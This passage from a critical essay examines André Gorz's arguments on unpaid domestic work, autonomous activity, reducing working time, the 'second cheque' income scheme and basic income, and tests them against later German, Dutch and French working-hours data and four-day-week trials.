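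Gorz applies the same reasoning to surrogate mothers, and then to payments for motherhood in general (pp. 150-152). He supports paying a mother so that she can raise her child without depending on anyone. But if the state pays her because society needs children, he argues, it can also ask for children of a particular kind. His example is the Nazi Lebensborn homes, where the regime bred what it considered a racial elite. The danger is less automatic than he suggests, because governments can pay family benefits to encourage births without choosing the parents. But he is right that a mother whose allowance depends on her usefulness has a weaker claim to it once the state wants fewer children.

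### Looking after a home and knitting a pullover

Work-for-oneself is useful, but the people who do it don't sell it. Gorz asks what would happen if they handed all of it over to professionals, and finds an answer in the Israeli kibbutzim (pp. 155-158). The early kibbutzim had communal kitchens and laundries. Children slept in a separate block and saw their parents for an hour or two in the evening. This saved labour, which the community needed elsewhere. As the kibbutzim grew richer, families began to take chores back, and parents insisted on keeping their children at night.

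Gorz concludes that people make a place their own partly by looking after it. If staff did everything, the rooms would have to suit the staff's routine, as they do in a hotel, and the residents would no longer feel at home. This argument is effective against handing over nearly all the housework but weak against hiring a cleaner for two hours a week, so Gorz's case against the cleaner has to rest on unequal pay and wasted time. He also wants work-for-oneself to extend beyond the home, and admires Scandinavian blocks of flats where residents share a workshop, a crèche and a kitchen for older tenants (p. 159).

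Autonomous activities differ because nobody needs their product. A designer who knits pullovers for sale has to study fashions and costs. Neighbours who set up a knitting workshop for their own pleasure do not count the hours, and spend many of them talking (p. 167). A faster machine would shorten an activity they enjoy. They may exchange what they make, but as gifts, and someone who carefully returned a pullover of equal value would cause offence. People can sometimes earn money from such an activity without spoiling it. A painter may sell pictures to go on painting, and Gorz objects only when the painter starts to choose subjects because they will sell.

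### Why Habermas's limit does not satisfy Gorz

Habermas had already argued for limits on money and administration. In his account, people share a "lifeworld", a stock of language, knowledge and norms that they take for granted and pass on by talking and reaching agreement. Money and state power can run an economy, but they damage this process when they take over areas such as education. Habermas calls this takeover the "colonization" of the lifeworld.

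Gorz thinks Habermas's account of the crisis is better than earlier ones, but "summary and essentially sociological" (p. 108). Habermas explains the limit by what society needs in order to reproduce itself. Gorz finds a much plainer explanation in people's own experience, from which they know that nobody can buy love or a concern for truth. Someone who refuses payment for affection does so without thinking about the transmission of culture (pp. 173-176). Gorz adds that upbringing never wholly determines who people are, so they can reject the norms they inherited. Treating the lifeworld simply as a heritage to defend would make it hard to ask how much repression and self-denial it imposes on the people who live in it (p. 178).

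The criticism is fair, but Gorz's own method of appealing to lived experience has trouble with disputed cases. One surrogate mother may be certain that she is giving a gift, while another feels that she has sold part of herself. People cannot use lived experience to decide which of them the law should follow. They need reasons that they can put to one another, and Habermas's emphasis on discussion is more helpful for that.

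### Who would do the unpaid work?

The most important inherited norm here is that women do the housework. In the Finnish survey, women did more than five hours of unpaid work a day and men less than two, while daughters did 1.2 hours and sons 0.7 (p. 135). If housework and care stay unpaid, women seem likely to keep doing them, both at home and in Gorz's mutual-aid networks.

Feminists have never agreed on a remedy for unpaid labour. Simonet (2026) describes their analyses of it, which began in the 1970s, as divided from the outset, sometimes harshly. Gorz rejects one proposal, wages for housework, whose supporters hoped to free women from economic dependence on men. He argues that the state would be paying women to stay at home, where they would lose the public standing that a job gives, and that men would have one more excuse not to help (pp. 161-162). He also rejects Illich's idea that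 women had more power when each sex kept to its own sphere, arguing that lords and villages imposed those spheres on couples. He wants men and women to share both housework and paid work, with both working part time (p. 164).

That would be a fair arrangement, but Gorz says little about how a woman is to get it. Weeks, in *The problem with work*, criticises the habit of picturing the household as a place of individual choice rather than power, and Gorz's ideal family closely fits that picture. He puts the home outside social control, and says that a couple's union has already ended in fact once one partner asks the law to regulate it (p. 164). A woman whose husband will not cook can then only persuade him or leave. Gorz does admit that most women still do more for their families than for themselves, and calls the equal family an unfinished achievement. He helps women most practically by supporting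 day nurseries, which give a mother time whatever her husband does, and which he says need no economic justification (p. 152).

Paid help at home frees women who can afford it from domestic tasks. When a CFDT pamphlet promised services for women who "wish to" escape these tasks, Gorz asked which women it meant, and who would take the tasks on (p. 156). A cleaner who frees another woman for her career still has her own housework to do when she gets home, but she also earns a wage. Castel quotes a 1994 article in which Gorz says that women demand paid work because even an unpleasant job frees them from the emotional blackmail and undefined obligations of a small community. This applies to the cleaner as much as to her employer, and Gorz's policy would leave her worse off unless shorter hours for everyone made a better job available to her.

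## How should saved working time be shared?

The cleaner can get a better job only if the people who hold such jobs give up some of their hours. Gorz thinks they can afford to, and he cites West German figures as evidence (pp. 8-9). Between 1955 and 1985, the country's output grew by a factor of 3.02 while the volume of work fell by 27 per cent. Each hour of work therefore produced about 4.1 times as much in 1985 as in 1955 (3.02 / 0.73).

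West Germans could have produced as much as they did in 1955 in 0.73 / 3.02, or about 24 per cent, of the hours they worked then. Someone on a 48-hour week could have cut it to less than twelve hours. Instead, nearly four-fifths of the gain, measured proportionally, went into producing more, and the rest into working less.

Gorz counts hours rather than jobs because the number of jobs can rise while the amount of work shrinks. From 1984 to 1986, total hours worked in West Germany fell by 350 million, the equivalent of more than 200,000 full-time jobs, yet the number of people employed rose by 200,000. Unions had negotiated a shorter week, and more people worked part time.

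He then projects the trend forward (pp. 227-228). Output was growing by about 2 per cent a year and output per hour by 3 to 4 per cent, so the economy needed roughly 2 per cent less work each year. Gorz concludes that it will need 22 per cent less in ten years and about a third less in fifteen. Both figures are too high, because a fall of 2 per cent a year compounds to only 18 per cent in ten years and 26 per cent in fifteen. Growth of 2 per cent a year would produce a 22 per cent rise in ten years.

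With this correction, a full-time year would fall from 1,600 hours to about 1,180 in fifteen years, which is above Gorz's target of 1,000. Also sharing the hours with the unemployed, whom he puts at 10 to 20 per cent, would reduce it to between 950 and 1,060. His target is therefore still within reach if the trend continues.

### A timetable for a shorter year

Some industries save labour much faster than others. If only an industry's own workers benefited from the time it saved, those in automated plants might earn a full wage for twenty or thirty hours a week while nurses, teachers and shop workers still worked the old hours (p. 191). Gorz considers this unjust, because society as a whole produces the savings. He wants everyone's hours to fall at the same rate, so hospitals and schools must recruit while factories cut staff more slowly than before.

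Cutting working hours takes preparation, so Gorz wants governments to announce each cut years ahead, for example four hours off the week every four years. Firms and public services would forecast how many workers they would need and with what skills, unions would negotiate over the forecasts, and colleges would adjust their courses (pp. 191-192). He prefers large cuts to gradual ones because a 2 per cent cut is less than ten minutes a day, and employers could cancel it out by making people work slightly faster (p. 214).

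Gorz points out that governments have managed armaments and space programmes in this way. But in those programmes the state decided what it wanted and bought it, whereas here it would have to foresee the needs of every hospital, hotel and building firm. A wrong forecast would leave some of them short of staff.

Managers object that skilled work cannot be divided. Albin Chalandon, a former chairman of the oil group Elf, wrote that a manager who worked less than sixty hours a week could not be doing the job properly (p. 193). Gorz replies that two people who share a post as a doctor or a university dean do it better than one (p. 235), though he cites no study to support this. He cares especially about these jobs because shorter hours would open them to more people.

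A year of 1,000 hours is 125 eight-hour days. People could work two or three days a week, or one month in two, and draw their income every month, as they already do during paid holidays (p. 209). The staff of each workshop or office would meet monthly or quarterly to divide up the days, taking account of family circumstances and distance from work as well as technical needs (p. 195). Public employees in Quebec already had a quota of 140 hours a month that they could arrange almost as they liked.

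Gorz would also let people save up time over several years or over a whole career, which would total 20,000 to 30,000 hours of work. He takes this idea from the Swedish economist Gösta Rehn, who proposed in 1960 that people should be able to take some of their retirement at any age. Gorz prefers long breaks because a few spare hours a week tend to go on chores and passive entertainment, while several months are enough to learn a trade or build a house (pp. 195-196).

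Irregular work was spreading anyway, on employers' terms. Gorz wants unions to make it a freedom for workers, and recalls that many skilled craftsmen once valued it as one. William Beveridge promoted Britain's labour exchanges to end this way of life. In 1910 he said they would stop the man who wanted to work once and "lie in bed for the rest of the week" (p. 213). Many others had worked irregularly because they could find nothing steadier, so Gorz's proposal depends on a secure income.

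### The second cheque

Suppose a worker earns 10 an hour for 1,600 hours, or 16,000 a year. If working time falls to 1,000 hours a year, the employer pays 10,000 and a public fund pays the other 6,000. Gorz calls the fund's payment a "second cheque", a term he takes from the French writer Guy Aznar (p. 201). If the employer had to pay all 16,000, an hour of labour would cost 60 per cent more. A highly automated firm, where wages are 5 to 10 per cent of costs, could afford this, but builders, farms and hospitals could not.

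Aznar wanted to finance the cheque with a tax on the productivity gains from robots. Gorz objects that this would discourage firms from buying robots, and instead proposes a tax on products, similar to VAT (pp. 202, 241). The rate would rise as a product became cheaper to make, and would be higher for products that society considered less desirable. The tax would apply to imports but not exports, so that domestic firms could still compete. In effect, buyers would give up some of the price cuts that automation makes possible, and would receive the money as income for their time off.

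The fund can distribute money, but people can keep their standard of living only if they produce as much as before. If the number of workers stays the same, output per hour has to rise by 60 per cent to make up for a fall in annual working time from 1,600 hours to 1,000. At 3.2 per cent growth a year, a rate within the range Gorz assumed, that takes fifteen years. Since the mid-2000s, however, productivity in the large economies of western Europe has grown by roughly 1 per cent a year or less. At 1 per cent, the same change takes 47 years, and purchasing power does not rise in the meantime.

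### Would people want the time?

Gorz's best evidence comes from Charly Boyadjian, the shoe worker whose workmates came to prefer thirty-two hours a week to forty-eight, even at lower pay. His account in the 1977 collection *Travailler deux heures par jour* also describes how the hours affected the men's lives outside the factory (pp. 117-118). During the long weeks, one man joked that he was better off at work because he was bored at home. Boyadjian sat on an anti-racist committee but found himself becoming more racist, because he was too tired to listen to anyone. Once the hours fell, the men made friends and talked about love, jealousy and family life. They also did less undeclared work, even though they earned less.

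The men might have felt differently if the loss of pay had been permanent. The terms were also fairly good, because their hours fell by a third and their pay by only a quarter. But the account gives a reason to distrust a simple survey. If someone had asked these men, while they still worked forty-eight hours a week, whether they wanted less work and less money, most would probably have said no, and within months they would have answered differently.

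### Should people have to earn the income?

In 1988 Gorz wanted income to be independent of the number of hours worked, but not of work itself (p. 208). People who fell far behind with their hours would get one or two warnings and then lose the second cheque (p. 211). He thought an income without any duty would leave its recipients outside society: "If it asks nothing of me, it rejects me" (p. 207). Someone who has done a share of the work can demand the income as a right, whereas someone on an allowance depends on taxpayers' goodwill.

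He also feared that a basic income might subsidise employers who offered only casual jobs. He saw a precedent in England, where the Speenhamland decision of 1795 guaranteed poor villagers a minimum income tied to the price of bread. According to Gorz, it allowed landowners to replace permanent labourers with men hired for the harvest, whom the parish then had to support for the rest of the year (pp. 204-205). Like wages for housework, a basic income might also serve as an excuse to keep women at home.

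In *Misères du présent, richesse du possible* (1997) Gorz gave up this condition and accepted a basic income for everyone, whether they worked or not. He insisted that it be enough to live on. Fourel and Gollain trace the change to his discussions with supporters of the idea, such as Philippe Van Parijs, and to his return to Marx's notes on knowledge as a productive force. If what people produce depends on imagination and on skills they develop outside work, it becomes hard to set the number of hours each person owes.

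Gorz gives two of his reasons in *Miseria del presente, ricchezza del possibile* (2017), a translated interview from 1998. One is that people now spend far more time acquiring their abilities than using them in production, so it is absurd to make income depend on hours of production alone. If the state paid people to learn instead, it would have to check that they were developing themselves usefully. He also objects to proposals to pay people for voluntary work, such as the American writer Jeremy Rifkin's, because volunteers who need the money are no longer volunteers.

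The second reason is a good objection to Rifkin, but it does not affect Gorz's earlier plan, which required ordinary paid work and left people free to spend the rest of their time as they liked. The first reason fits a software designer better than a bus driver or a nurse, whose shifts are still easy to count. In *Gorz contre lui-même*, the economist Jean-Marie Harribey disputes the related claim that surplus labour, the part of labour from which employers profit, loses its meaning once work can't be measured in time. He argues that nobody could ever measure the surplus in hours beforehand, because it appears only in money, after the product is sold.

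A stronger reason appears in *Quel type de travail prend fin ?* (2017), an interview that Gorz gave in 1997. He says that about half of all workers were already in insecure jobs or in part-time jobs they had not chosen. A 35-hour or 32-hour week does little for someone who can find only fifteen hours of work. The 1988 plan dealt with this by obliging society to offer everyone enough work, but if society fails to do so, the plan punishes people for a shortage they did not cause. Gorz still wanted workers to choose their hours and share out the remaining jobs. He also admitted that a sufficient income was not yet possible, and blamed this on large companies that paid hardly any tax.

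Castel agrees with Gorz about shorter hours, so long as workers keep their rights, but considers Gorz's change of mind about a sufficient income a serious mistake. He thinks such an income would have to be at least close to the minimum wage, which would cost tens or even hundreds of billions of euros. French governments were struggling to find 2 billion for a benefit worth less than half of that wage. So in practice the income would be too low to live on, and employers could hire people cheaply because the state already paid part of their living costs. Gorz himself had made a very similar argument about Speenhamland.

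Castel also objects that Gorz underrates labour law and social insurance. Workers won these as rights attached to their jobs through a century of struggle. He argues that an income paid regardless of work would break the link between rights and jobs and give up the fight to renew it. He favours union proposals for rights that workers would keep as they move between jobs.

That argument is persuasive against replacing social insurance with a small allowance, but weaker against a basic income paid on top of social insurance, since people who receive one can more easily turn down a bad job. The second cheque avoids most of the objection because people earn it through work. But at 1,000 hours a year, it would make up three-eighths of their income, and a hostile government could cut it just as it could cut an allowance.

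### Is there a fixed amount of work?

Economists often object to work-sharing because the amount of work in an economy is not fixed. If shorter hours make labour more expensive, firms may hire fewer people, and if skilled workers go home early, others who depend on them may have less to do. Employment can also grow without a cut in hours, as new products and services create jobs.

Gorz does not assume that the amount of work is fixed. He criticises trade unionists for thinking of shorter hours as sharing out "a fixed volume of work and resources", and describes a process in which work shrinks and wealth grows (p. 200). The second cheque also answers part of the objection, because an hour of work costs the employer no more than before. But Gorz assumes that the economy will need less and less labour, and he gives too little thought to how cutting hours might change the amount of work firms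 want.

Attac, a campaign group critical of free markets, calls the early version of his claim partly contestable. Castel cites figures collected by Denis Clerc and Dominique Méda showing that the number of jobs in the European Union rose by 16 per cent between 1997 and 2007. Gorz could reply that these are jobs, not hours, but the average worker's hours would have had to fall by about 14 per cent over those ten years for the volume of work to stay level, and they fell by much less. He could also say, as he does in a note, that servants' work and other artificial jobs hide part of the decline (p. 214). This makes his claim hard to refute, since he can discount any new job he considers unnecessary.

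Later German figures measure work in hours, as Gorz wanted. According to the Institute for Employment Research, people in reunified Germany worked about 60 billion hours in 1991, fewer than 57 billion in 2005 and about 61 billion in 2024. So the volume of work did not fall by a quarter or a third. But between 1991 and 2024 the number of people at work rose by nearly a fifth, and the average working year became about a seventh shorter. Germans shared a roughly constant amount of work among more people, largely through part-time jobs, but part-time workers received no second cheque.

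The Netherlands went further in the same direction. In a 1997 interview, Gorz said he found the Dutch model interesting because 37 per cent of the workforce had part-time jobs with legal protection. According to an editor's note, the share was 50 per cent in 2016, when the average working week was about thirty hours. German and Italian left-wing parties had hoped to reach a week of that length by 2000 (p. 190). But Dutch women work part time far more often than men, so the average does not show the unequal division of paid work and housework that Gorz wanted to end.

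### Shorter hours by law and by experiment

France came closest to Gorz's method. Laws passed in 1998 and 2000 cut the statutory working week from 39 hours to 35, starting in 2000 for firms with more than twenty employees and in 2002 for smaller ones. Most employees kept the same monthly pay. The state helped employers afford this by reducing their social contributions, which worked somewhat like a second cheque paid to the firm.

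The policy created about 350,000 jobs between 1998 and 2002, according to official French estimates. The shorter week's share of these jobs is disputed, because the lower contributions also made labour cheaper, many firms held back pay rises, and the economy was growing quickly. The laws also let firms vary the length of the week over the year, so some workers got irregular hours they had not chosen. The full-time year was set at 1,600 hours, the figure Gorz had wanted to start from.

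Average hours are now lower than that, but still well above his target. In 2024 they were roughly 1,330 a year in Germany and just under 1,500 in France, according to the OECD. These averages include part-time workers, so full-time workers average more hours.

*Work time reduction via a 4-day workweek finds improvements in workers' well-being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, 2025) describes recent, narrower trials of a four-day week, involving 2,896 employees in 141 organisations in six countries. The organisations first reorganised their work to save time, then cut hours for six months without cutting pay. Employees reported less burnout, greater job satisfaction and better health, while staff at twelve comparison companies showed no such pattern.

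The organisations had volunteered, so they probably expected to manage with fewer hours. The employees also assessed their own well-being and knew what the trial was for. The results support Boyadjian's account of what rest does for people, this time without a loss of pay. They provide little evidence about unemployment, because the organisations were trying to do the same work in less time, not to hire more people. A hospital ward that needs nurses around the clock cannot save a fifth of their hours by holding fewer meetings. It has to hire more nurses, and somebody has to pay them, which is the problem Gorz designed the second cheque to solve.
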